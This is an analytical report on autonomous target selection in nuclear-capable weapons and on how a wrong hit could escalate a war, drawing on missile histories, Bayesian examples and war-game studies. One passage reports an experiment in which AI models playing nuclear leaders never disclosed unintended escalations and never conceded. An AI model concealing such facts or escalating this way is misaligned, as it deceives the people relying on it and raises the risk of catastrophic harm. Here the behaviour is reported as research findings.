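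The most recent broad survey is Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which the Stockholm institute SIPRI published in February. Saalman writes that China has built precision guidance and manoeuvrability into its DF-26 missile and its hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and then glide and turn at more than five times the speed of sound. Both features help steer a weapon but do not choose its target.

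The DF-17 carries one of these glide vehicles. Hruby and Miller found widespread speculation in 2021 that the glide vehicle could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and could be partly autonomous, but Chinese officials had not confirmed either capability. Outside analysts mostly regard the DF-17 as a conventional weapon with a possible nuclear option. If it has a version that homes on ships, no public evidence connects that version with a nuclear warhead.

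Saalman's survey lists the CJ-10, a land-attack cruise missile, under autonomy and swarming. Saalman calls it dual-capable, though not every Western assessment agrees. Hruby and Miller also saw some evidence that China was using AI to make it more autonomous. A land-attack missile can use that autonomy to avoid hills, resist jamming or recognise a building that planners have already selected, but none of these involves choosing a target. Hruby and Miller separately list the YJ-100, an anti-ship missile that analysts usually describe as a relative of the CJ-10. The YJ-100 needs a seeker to find ships and has no known nuclear role. China therefore seems to have divided the roles between two missiles, as the US Navy did with its two Tomahawks.

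Governments publish little, so Saalman relies on technical, media and industry reports as well as official documents. These reports can show that engineers have worked on a function. They are less reliable on whether a missile in service has it, and least reliable on whether the nuclear version of that missile does.

### Russian anti-ship missiles

Russia is the country most likely to have nuclear weapons with ship-seeking radar. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed anti-ship missiles, torpedoes and anti-aircraft missiles among the shorter-range nuclear weapons in Russia's active stockpile. All three kinds normally have seekers. Moscow pledged in 1991 to remove such warheads from its surface ships and attack submarines, so they should be in storage ashore in peacetime.

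The clearest candidate for a nuclear weapon at degree 3 today is Granit, a Soviet missile whose seeker chooses among the ships in a group. Some older Russian submarines still carry it. There is good evidence that it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, but the missile is old enough that Russia may have stopped maintaining the nuclear ones.

Zircon, a hypersonic missile that can attack ships or land targets, is newer, and the navy is still equipping its fleet with it. In November 2026 the navy commissioned the Perm, the first submarine with Zircon as standard equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Nuclear Submarine Perm, First Standard Carrier of Zircon Missiles* (2026). The evidence for a nuclear version is weaker. Cole includes Zircon among six nuclear-powered or nuclear-capable weapons that Putin advertised in 2018, but Lemmer's list of the weapons in Putin's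 March 2018 speech includes Poseidon and four others, not Zircon. Western analysts often mark the missile as possibly nuclear, and public evidence establishes little more than that.

Zircon's speed would reduce the danger of a wrong choice. At an average of six times the speed of sound, well below the top speed Russia claims, it would fly 500 kilometres in less than five minutes. A 30-knot ship could move about 2.3 nautical miles in that time, so it would be somewhere within an area of 17 square nautical miles, compared with about 320 for a Granit at full range.

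The version matters for Russia's Kalibr family of cruise missiles. Analysts generally regard the land-attack version as nuclear-capable and the anti-ship version, which has a radar seeker, as conventional, so describing Kalibr as a nuclear-capable missile that hunts ships combines two different weapons. Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Russia says it can hit ships. Its known combat use has been against land targets in Ukraine, which is poor evidence of what it could do against a moving fleet.

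Nobody outside Russia can be sure that even a nuclear-armed Granit would use its seeker. But Russia has, or recently had, all the parts of a nuclear weapon that selects its own target within a small area. There is no comparable evidence for any other country.

### American and Indian weapons

The B-21, the new American bomber, often comes up in discussions of nuclear autonomy because the Air Force designed it to fly with or without a crew. But it is a launch platform, and its autonomy is separate from what its missiles and bombs aim at. Hruby and Miller report that the plan is for the bomber to operate autonomously only on non-nuclear missions. Horowitz and colleagues quote General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, as saying in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" for the nuclear mission.

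The United States is also developing two nuclear cruise missiles, the Long Range Stand Off missile for bombers and a new missile for submarines. Officially, both are for use against land targets. The Navy is putting its new ship-finding seeker on the conventional Tomahawk, so the seeker and the nuclear warhead are again on different missiles. The guidance of the new nuclear weapons is secret, so placing them at degree 2 is an inference from their role and earlier American practice. Hruby and Miller add that every American statement up to 2021 ruled out autonomy in nuclear delivery vehicles.

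Saalman finds more official material on AI and nuclear forces in the United States than in China or India. The US material describes AI for diagnostics, maintenance, planning and managing the stockpile, as well as tests of AI-piloted aircraft that could support nuclear platforms. An AI-piloted escort might help a nuclear bomber survive, but planners would still assign the bomber crew's target.

In India, Saalman finds AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and Prithvi. Software that helps build a missile does not choose its target. India is also developing underwater drones for surveillance, decoy and strike missions. Saalman thinks these could have nuclear uses in the future but sees no strong connection yet.

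British and French nuclear forces raise fewer questions. Britain has only submarine-launched ballistic missiles. France has those and an air-launched cruise missile, which it intends for land targets.

### What outsiders can see

Large objects, explosions, long test flights and radioactive leaks are hard to hide. Satellite images showed what appeared to be Poseidon's launch tubes at Severodvinsk in 2021, according to Lemmer, and Russian military bloggers reported the Khabarovsk's first voyage while the shipyard and state media said nothing. Speeches are public but mix fact with advertising.

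Satellite photographs can't show how a weapon chooses its target. Two torpedoes could look identical even if one was programmed to explode at fixed coordinates and the other to look for the loudest group of ships. A visible sensor on the nose wouldn't prove that a torpedo chooses its own target, since it might use sonar only to avoid the seabed. Engineers could also change the software years after analysts had correctly described the weapon, without altering anything visible.

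If Russia tested Poseidon against an old ship that changed course after the launch, and Poseidon followed it without receiving updates, that would be strong evidence that Poseidon has a seeker. Wreckage can be even better evidence, as it was with the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, but Poseidon's tests take place in Arctic waters, where Russia can control access and recover what sinks.

How much weight to give the lack of evidence depends on how likely it is that evidence would have come to light. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Poseidon can select targets, and that outsiders would have had only a 10% chance of discovering it. The analyst then learns that nobody has found anything. If there are no false alarms, the revised probability is:

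(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

The estimate has barely moved, from 20% to 18%. Suppose the analyst also starts with a 20% estimate that Russia has secretly finished another large submarine, but outsiders would have a 95% chance of noticing it. If nobody has seen one, the estimate drops to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lack of sightings is much stronger evidence against a hidden submarine than against hidden software.

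Official silence is also stronger evidence in some countries than in others. Putin has boasted about nearly every other feature of Poseidon, so his silence about a seeker for hunting carriers is slight evidence that it doesn't have one, although he might not want to help American engineers design decoys. American programmes have to go through Congress and produce budget documents and public reports, which give outsiders more chances to notice a nuclear missile that selects its own target. China publishes much less, and Hruby and Miller could describe its intentions for autonomy in nuclear weapons only as "unstated".

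## Why could a hit on the wrong target escalate a war?

A hit on the wrong target could escalate a war because the victim's leaders would judge the attack by what it destroyed. They wouldn't know what the attacker had ordered, so they would have to infer the intention from the size and location of the explosion. If the weapon chose the wrong target, they may retaliate for an attack that nobody intended.

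### A strike on a destroyer that hits a port

Suppose a country losing a conventional war at sea orders one nuclear strike on an enemy destroyer hundreds of miles from land. Its leaders hope to frighten the enemy into stopping. They choose this target to signal restraint, since the strike would kill a few hundred sailors but destroy no city, and the enemy can see that they could have done far worse.

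Suppose a nuclear weapon is sent to attack a destroyer, but the ship has left by the time the weapon arrives. The software follows the loudest group of ships it can detect into a naval port, and the warhead explodes in the harbour. The attacker ordered a limited strike, but the victim sees nothing to suggest that it was limited.

Horowitz and colleagues thought the United States would be less likely to see a Russian strike with Poseidon as limited if it hit a population centre, critical infrastructure or a major military facility, or if the wider damage passed some threshold. A strike on a naval port could meet all of these conditions. They were discussing targets that Russia had chosen, but the damage would look the same if the weapon had chosen them.

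The victim would probably retaliate in proportion to its loss, so if it lost a port, it might destroy one of the attacker's ports. If the weapon had been meant for a ship and carried no radio, the attacker might not yet know it had hit a port. It would see one of its own ports destroyed in return for what it believed was a single ship. Each government would then think the other had moved the nuclear war from sea to land. The attacker would probably learn of its mistake from satellites and news reports within hours, but it might have retaliated by then.

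A different error could do less damage but cause more alarm. If the weapon sank a nearby command ship instead of the destroyer, the explosion would still be at sea and the dead would still be military, but the victim would have lost the admiral's staff and the radios that linked the fleet to its government. The victim could mistake the strike for an attempt to paralyse the fleet before a larger attack. A seeker that homes on strong radio signals would tend to select the kind of command post that American planners in the 1970s wanted to spare so that somebody could order a halt.

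An error can also make a strike look weaker than the attacker intended. If the weapon destroyed an old freighter, the victim might think the attack had failed. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how a side whose nuclear signal is missed may conclude that the enemy has ignored it, and escalate further.

Even a strike on the right ship might not end the war. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* quotes the US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said Russia held a "mistaken expectation" that limited nuclear use could paralyse NATO. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money relates the journalist William Langewiesche's account of a 1983 war game in which the US defence secretary played. In the game, NATO answered a chemical and biological attack in Germany with small nuclear weapons meant to control escalation.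 The Soviet side went slightly further, NATO responded, and the exchange got out of control. A wrong hit therefore adds to a risk that the attacker already accepted by ordering the strike.

### Why "the weapon chose wrongly" is hard to believe

The attacker could tell the victim that the weapon had made a mistake. Whether the victim should believe this depends on how likely a mistake was compared with a deliberate attack. Suppose the victim's analysts had thought that if the enemy used one nuclear weapon, there was an 80% chance it would aim at a ship and a 20% chance it would aim at a port. A weapon aimed at the port destroys it 90% of the time, and a weapon sent after a ship hits the port by mistake 2% of the time. Once the port is gone, the chance that it was a mistake is:

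(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

Even analysts who had expected an attack at sea should now be about 92% sure that the enemy meant to destroy the port, which leaves about an 8% chance of a mistake. The attacker's denial should raise that chance only if a guilty government would be less likely than an innocent one to claim a mistake. If an innocent government always would and a guilty one would half the time, the chance of a mistake rises to 15%, but it stays at 8% if both always would.

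These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the excuse is most believable for an unreliable weapon. If the victim knew that such weapons hit ports by mistake 20% of the time, the chance that this strike was a mistake would be 47% even before any denial. A state is unlikely to announce that its nuclear weapons are so unreliable, and if it says so only after destroying a port, the victim has little reason to believe it.

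People may also be quicker to see intent than this calculation suggests. In experiments on wartime conduct, Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020, *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*) found that people infer intent from harmful results. The participants were citizens, whereas national leaders have intelligence staff who can argue that the harm was unintended. But leaders also have to answer to citizens.

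Proof that the strike was a mistake would be slow to arrive. Investigators learned how the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia chose its targets by examining its computer, but a nuclear weapon's computer would be destroyed in the explosion. The attacker could hand over its launch orders and software, but that would expose military secrets, and the victim would suspect a forgery. The victim's own sonar or radar records might be more convincing. If they showed the weapon circling the destroyer's last position before turning towards the port, that would be good evidence that it had been searching for the ship. Analysts would still need time to find and interpret the track, if anyone had recorded it.

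Past accidents also suggest that machine failure is seldom the whole explanation. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines four American cases, including the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot missiles hitting friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. In each case, decisions by procurement officials and contractors about the software contributed to the danger, and operators made mistakes too. Americans needed long investigations to establish these causes in their own forces, so an enemy would be unlikely to work them out within hours. Even if the victim accepted that the weapon had malfunctioned, it might still blame the government that launched it.

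How long the victim can wait before deciding how to respond depends on what it fears will come next. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Schelling (1960) argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A state whose forces can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence after an accident, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Schelling thought that telling the enemy about an accident and asking it to wait could help. But he was mainly discussing accidents and false alarms before a war, whereas a government that had just ordered a nuclear strike would be asking its victim to believe that only the choice of target was accidental.

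### A weapon that is still on its way

A government that changes its mind after launching a weapon needs some way to stop it. This matters for a torpedo crossing an ocean but hardly matters for a ballistic missile, since nobody is likely to negotiate a ceasefire in 30 minutes. Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long the Poseidon torpedo would take to reach New York by a direct route at its reported top speed of 70 knots. The last column adds the time that would remain if the two sides agreed to stop fighting ten hours after the launch.

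| Launch point | Distance (miles) | Time to New York | Time left after ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | about 10.5 hours | under an hour |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | about 41 hours | about 31 hours |
| Bear Island, Barents Sea | 4,000 | about 57 hours | about 47 hours |

After a launch from the Denmark Strait, Moscow would have 31 hours of peace to deal with its own torpedo. Moscow could try to recall the torpedo, if Poseidon has that function and the order could reach it underwater. It could also warn Washington and help the US Navy sink the torpedo, but Washington might take the warning as a threat. If Moscow said nothing and the recall failed, the Americans would reasonably conclude that Russia had negotiated in bad faith.

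Horowitz and colleagues attribute this problem less to automation than to other features of Poseidon, and a torpedo heading for fixed coordinates would cause it too. But Moscow could say which ships to move or which harbour to empty only if it knew where the torpedo was going, and it would not know that if the torpedo selected its own target. The ceasefire would also change which ships the seeker found. Warships might be heading home, with the weapon following them towards the coast, and merchant ships might be returning to waters they had avoided during the fighting.

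Designers could make a weapon shut down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This would protect a ceasefire, but an enemy could defeat the weapon by jamming the signal. A state worried about its second strike would therefore probably prefer a weapon that continues unless it receives an order to stop. A timer that disabled the weapon after a set number of hours would need no radio. It would limit how long the danger lasted, but not what the weapon could hit before then.

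Schelling also foresaw that two countries on high alert would each hesitate to relax first, and suggested they would need to stand down together. That would be hard to arrange while one side's nuclear torpedo was still at sea and nobody knew where it was heading.

### Responding before the weapon arrives

The victim may also react before anything explodes. Acton found that leaders who lack clear evidence about whether a weapon is nuclear tend to assume that it is. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials assumed that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba carried nuclear weapons, although they had little direct evidence. An American president who learned that a Poseidon was approaching would probably also assume that it carried a nuclear warhead, even though Putin says it can carry a conventional one.

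Acton argues that once a missile is in the air, leaders have only minutes to choose, essentially, between doing nothing and launching a nuclear response. Optimists think leaders would wait, because a small attack does not threaten their ability to retaliate. Pessimists answer that leaders might mistake a small attack for the start of a large one. Acton thinks a nuclear response at this stage is probably unlikely, and notes that only the United States and Russia are equipped to order one before the warheads land, though China may be developing that ability.

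Acton considers uncertainty before launch more dangerous than uncertainty after it, because it can last for weeks and leaders have milder options than nuclear war, so they are more likely to act. A slow torpedo such as Poseidon would give them similar options after launch. If the US Navy detected it a day away, it could hunt the torpedo, clear harbours, scatter the fleet and attack the submarine that had launched it, while the president put nuclear forces on alert. Each step might be sensible, but together they could look to Moscow like preparations for a first strike. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have led the Soviet Union to begin its own.

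Not knowing the target would add to the pressure. A torpedo hunting an aircraft carrier and a torpedo heading for New York could follow the same course for a day. A spy or an intercepted message might reveal a preset target, but if the software had not yet chosen one, even the full launch order would not show where the torpedo was going. Other countries along the route might also think they were the target.

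None of this applies if the victim never detects the weapon. Putin has described Poseidon as quiet, but the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this.

### Experiments on automated and accidental attacks

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people in Britain respond to nuclear threats that a computer would carry out. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030. Participants read a vague warning from Putin, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacked Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

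The table gives the effect of automating the threat, compared with the same threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Opposition to defying it | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
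| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The second study used milder wording and did not say that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39% either way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

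The experiments tested automated launch, but the weapon did not choose its own target in either version. They also measured reactions to a threat, whereas a country hit by mistake has to interpret an attack that has already happened. Still, the public thought a computer more likely than Putin to start a nuclear war by mistake, while the politicians saw little difference. If that pattern held after a real strike, politicians, who are closer to the decision about how to respond, might be less ready than their voters to blame a machine.

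*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan. An American AI-enabled weapon then misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the accident did so again 94% of the time. Of those that had chosen calming actions, 65% switched to aggressive ones. China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. The players represented the country that owned the weapon and knew it had misfired, so the experiment did not test whether China would have believed the strike was an accident.

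*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) looks at how the victim sees an unintended escalation, using AI models in place of people. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 18 of them, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only that model. The models never disclosed that an escalation had been unintended, and their opponents took it for deliberate aggression.

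This is close to the danger of hitting the wrong target, but the models were unusually belligerent. None of them ever chose to concede or withdraw, even under acute pressure. They might have responded aggressively even to an apology, and human leaders would have more reason to offer one.

A government whose command system has just been damaged, for example by the loss of a command ship, may fear that a nuclear attack will follow, and an experiment on hacking gives some support to that fear. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players, in which some teams could attack the computers that controlled the other side's nuclear forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack in one scenario.

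Other research covers how people judge their own side's weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) examines how the level of a drone's autonomy affects how much Americans blame its operators for mistakes that kill civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises an experiment in which information about the risk of misidentified targets had similar effects on support for such weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People may be less forgiving of an enemy's weapon than of their own. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to a nuclear explosion that the attacker blames on its weapon's choice of target.

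### Past accidents did not start a nuclear war

The best objection to the argument comes from history. Horowitz and colleagues concede that accidents have often raised tension between countries but have not led to escalation, and that no war is known to have started by accident. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Full-scale war also did not follow when an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024, or when Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel that April. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) go further and argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but would not be its cause.

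This is good evidence that one mistake doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war, but weaker evidence that the risk is small because, as with missile tests, the run without a failure is short. After 20 serious accidents between nuclear powers and no war, the chance of war after each accident could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Most of those accidents also happened when neither country had much reason to fight. A Foreign Affairs essay excerpted by the Rising Powers Initiative makes this point about the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Neither incident threatened the vital interests of both countries, so the calm that followed is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real crisis. The response to the loss of the spy plane over Cuba is a stronger example of restraint, because the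 crisis was acute, but only one pilot died and no nuclear weapon exploded.

If a nuclear weapon hit the wrong target, a government would already have chosen to use it. The leaders in Lin-Greenberg's examples (Foreign Affairs, 2024) held back partly to avoid a nuclear war or a much larger conventional one, but the victim of a nuclear strike would already be in a nuclear war. It would have to decide how to respond even if the weapon had hit the right ship. No nuclear-armed state has ever been in that position. Lin-Greenberg also mentions the opposing view that leaders might respond with major strikes if they mistook a limited action for a threat to their country's existence. They would be more likely to make that mistake if a port were destroyed than if a destroyer were sunk.

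Fear could also make leaders more careful. After one nuclear explosion, they would know that a mistaken reply could kill millions of people, and a country with missile submarines safely at sea could spend days investigating before it responded. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all have such submarines. A smaller nuclear power might keep most of its deterrent in one or two harbours, and if the weapon strayed into one of them, it could destroy the forces that would have allowed that country to wait.

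## How could a strike on one country hit another?

A nuclear strike on one country could hit another in four ways. First, the weapon's seeker could mistake a third country's ship, aircraft or base for its target. Second, the weapon could stray over a border, or defenders could bring it down over a country on its route. Third, blast or fallout from a hit on the right target could cross a border. Fourth, an outsider could interfere with the weapon to set two states against each other. Only the first requires a weapon that selects its own target, but target selection could make some of the others worse.

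| Route | Possible with fixed coordinates? | What target selection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker accepts a third country's ship, aircraft or base | No | Creates the danger |
| Weapon strays, or defenders bring it down | Yes | Little, unless a long search takes the weapon near other countries |
| Blast or fallout crosses a border | Yes | Planners cannot check the wind and distances for a place they did not choose |
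| Outsider interferes | Yes | A decoy could mislead the seeker without anyone hacking the weapon |

### A seeker that accepts a third country's ship

Homing missiles have hit an Indian freighter and a Russian airliner during other countries' exercises. In the earlier calculation with 20 other ships near the target, the weapon hit one of them 18.5% of the time. If 15 of the 20 belonged to third countries and were as easy to mistake for the target as the other five, the chance of hitting a third country's ship would be about 14%.

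One merchant ship can involve several countries. A tanker might fly Panama's flag, belong to a Greek company and have a Filipino crew. The weapon could also find the right ship in another country's port. For example, an American aircraft carrier is based at Yokosuka in Japan.

An attack during the Iran-Iraq War shows how a third country might react. In October 1987, a Silkworm homing anti-ship missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in Kuwaiti waters. Neither Kuwait nor the United States was officially a party to the war. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, and three days later American warships attacked Iranian oil platforms.

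In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice observed that nobody could have aimed a Silkworm at that particular ship from more than 100 kilometres away. The operators could only have programmed the missile to hit something in Kuwaiti waters, which would put it at degree 3. The Court also found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired it. The United States, a third country, had retaliated within days, on disputed evidence, for a hit on a ship that probably nobody had selected.

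Five months earlier, the United States had not retaliated for a deadlier attack, in which an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it a mistake and later paid about $27 million to the victims' families. The United States was leaning towards Iraq at the time, which probably made Iraq's explanation easier to accept. The pilot had picked out the ship as a radar contact, so the case is weak evidence about seekers.

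### Missiles and drones that crossed borders

Weapons have strayed into other countries many times without selecting a target there. None of the weapons in the table chose where it hit.

| Date | Weapon | Where it fell | Apparent cause | Damage | Diplomatic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1956 | American Snark cruise missile | Probably Brazil | Guidance drift, then a failed destruct system | None known | No known dispute |
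| July 1970 | American Athena test rocket | Durango, Mexico | Last stage fired too early | Small crater, slight contamination | Joint search and negotiated clean-up |
| March 2022 | Indian BrahMos cruise missile | Near Mian Channu, Pakistan | Officers departed from procedure | A wall | Protest, inquiry, three dismissals |
| March 2022 | Soviet-built Tu-141 drone | Zagreb, Croatia | Unclear | About 40 parked cars | Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it |
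| November 2022 | Air-defence missile, probably Ukrainian | Przewodów, Poland | Missed a Russian missile | Two deaths | NATO held Russia ultimately responsible |
| July 2026 | Russian Kh-101 cruise missile | Eastern Poland | Unknown | Crater in a field | Poland saw no sign that it was the target |
| November 2026 | Three Russian Kh-101s | South-eastern Poland | Disputed | No casualties | Poland alleged a provocation, NATO held emergency talks |

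The Snark was America's first long-range cruise missile, designed to carry a nuclear warhead. On a test flight towards Puerto Rico, it drifted eight miles to the right for every 100 miles it flew and did not respond to steering commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004). Range stations across the Caribbean signalled it to destroy itself, but this failed because the voltage on board had dropped too low to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. Fighters took off too late to catch the missile, and radar operators last saw it off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

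Nobody knows for certain where the lost Snark missile came down. CSIS's *SM-62 Snark* says that a farmer found it in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine is more cautious about the find, because another report placed it in Maranhão, 2,800 miles from the launch site, and the missile probably had fuel for only about 2,450 miles. Later Snarks had a second power supply to prevent the same failure. A remote destruct system would be just as useful for a weapon that had selected the wrong target, but only if it worked when needed.

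The Athena was a small rocket that the US Air Force used to study how warheads re-enter the atmosphere. One launched from Utah in 1970 should have landed in New Mexico but came down in Mexico. Its fourth stage fired before the mid-course correction, which added about 400 nautical miles to its flight (Eckles, 2021, *In 1970, An Athena Missile Went Deep Into Mexico*). If a missile approaching Pyongyang from the north overshot by that much, it would cross the whole of South Korea.

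The rocket carried two small sources of radioactive cobalt-57. A search aircraft with radiation detectors found the crash site three weeks later. *USAF Accidentally Launched Rocket into Mexico's Mapimi Desert 45 Years Ago* (Barclay, 2015) describes a memo in which Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that Mexico was willing to help with the search. Mexico also reminded the US government that an American Pershing missile had crashed just inside the Mexican border in 1967.

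Radiation at the site was only about 0.6 millirem an hour, but the two governments spent weeks negotiating how to reduce it to 0.5. An American team then arrived by train, without military markings, and took away 60 drums of soil. The operation cost $104,000. Barclay writes of hundreds of tons of soil, but Eckles, who gives a much more detailed account of the clean-up, says that newspapers greatly exaggerated the amount. Barclay also links cobalt-57 to bombs designed to spread contamination, though the isotope usually associated with such bombs is cobalt-60.

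In the 1960s the Air Force considered testing Minuteman missiles from their base in Montana. One memorandum warned that if a missile's thrust failed to shut off, the missile could fly over Canada and Western Europe and into Africa. The Air Force held the tests on the California coast instead.

India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival, on March 9, 2022, and two days later blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. By then the Pakistani military had held a news conference about it. The missile was unarmed and landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. In August the Indian air force blamed the accident on three officers who had departed from standard procedures and dismissed them, DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports,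 so India's first explanation was at best incomplete. Pakistan summoned the Indian envoy to protest, according to Dawn's *India sacks 3 for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March*, but did not fire back.

A Tu-141 drone that crashed in Zagreb had flown from Ukraine across Romania and Hungary, both NATO members. Croatian officials said it had carried explosives. After an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, early news reports blamed Russian missiles. Within a day, NATO's secretary general said the cause was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired to defend against a Russian attack. If Poland had retaliated against Russia because of the first reports, it would have attacked the wrong country.

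### Poland in 2026

The Kh-101 is a long-range cruise missile that navigates to coordinates people have chosen, so it works at degree 2. It is the conventional version of the Kh-102, which analysts regard as a nuclear weapon. On July 30, 2026, a Kh-101 with a live explosive charge flew about 100 kilometres into Poland and blew a crater ten metres wide in a field, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). The Irish Times' *Nato says it will ‘defend territory’ after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026) reported that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said there was no reason to think Poland had been the target.

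Tusk judged the next incident differently, calling it a probable provocation. Three Kh-101 missiles came down in south-eastern Poland on November 20, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. They fell about 35 kilometres from where European troops were training for a possible postwar mission to Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). In September, Tusk had told parliament that Polish intelligence expected Russia to strike countries supporting Ukraine and call the strikes accidents, YAC News reports. The Kremlin denied the accusations over the November missiles.

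Experts needed time to identify what had fallen. Polish officials first counted two missiles and a suspected drone, but three days later prosecutors said all three were Kh-101 missiles made at a plant near Moscow in the previous few weeks, according to Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026).

The number of missiles offers some evidence about Russia's intentions. Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia used 72 Kh-101s that night (Vivdych, 2026, *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old*). If each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, an invented figure that is probably too high, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 3.6%. At 0.1% each, it would be about one in 18,000.

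Three independent accidents therefore look unlikely, but the errors may have had a common cause, such as jamming, a faulty batch of missiles or a mistake in planning a shared route. The calculation doesn't distinguish such an error from a deliberate attack. A country hit by several nuclear weapons with the same flawed seeker would also struggle to tell whether the attack was deliberate.

In all seven cases, the country where the weapon fell did not retaliate by force. This is encouraging, especially in the case of Pakistan, but none of the weapons carried a nuclear warhead and only one incident killed anyone. Poland held back in November even though it suspected that Russia had hit it on purpose. It asked for more NATO forces, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Kh-101 missile and jet drone land in eastern Poland* (2026), and began to discuss shooting down missiles before they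 arrived.

A neighbour could also join a war by attacking a weapon that seemed to threaten it. Radek Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, argued that shooting down an approaching missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence. A country that saw a nuclear torpedo searching for a target off its coast would have an even stronger reason to attack the torpedo.

Bringing down a nuclear weapon would probably not cause a nuclear explosion, but it could still contaminate the place where the weapon fell. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off near the village of Palomares and scattered plutonium. Poseidon and Burevestnik, Russia's two nuclear-powered weapons, could also release radioactive material from their reactors.

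### Fallout from a strike on the right target

An explosion at ground level draws up soil, which becomes radioactive and falls back downwind. Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard US government handbook, published a simple formula for how far the contamination reaches. The distance, in miles, to the edge of the area where the reference dose rate is at least 100 rads an hour is:

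distance = 8.9 × W^0.45

W is the weapon's yield in kilotons. The reference rate is what a detector would measure in the open one hour after the explosion if all the fallout had already landed.

| Yield | Distance downwind |
|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 25 miles |
| 100 kilotons | 71 miles |
| 2 megatons | 272 miles |

Fallout from the 100-kiloton weapon would take nearly five hours to travel 71 miles, and much of its radioactivity would decay on the way. A person at that distance who stayed outdoors for the next 24 hours would receive about 110 rads, enough to make some people ill but rarely enough to kill. People closer to the explosion would receive more. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 25 miles from Poland, so a strike on its military facilities could seriously contaminate Polish territory if the wind blew that way.

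The formula assumes a steady wind of 15 miles an hour, an explosion on the ground and a weapon that gets all its energy from fission. If half the energy came from fusion, the dose at each distance would be about half. Rain or changing winds could create dangerous patches of fallout elsewhere. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground would produce very little local fallout, and planners can choose that height for many targets.

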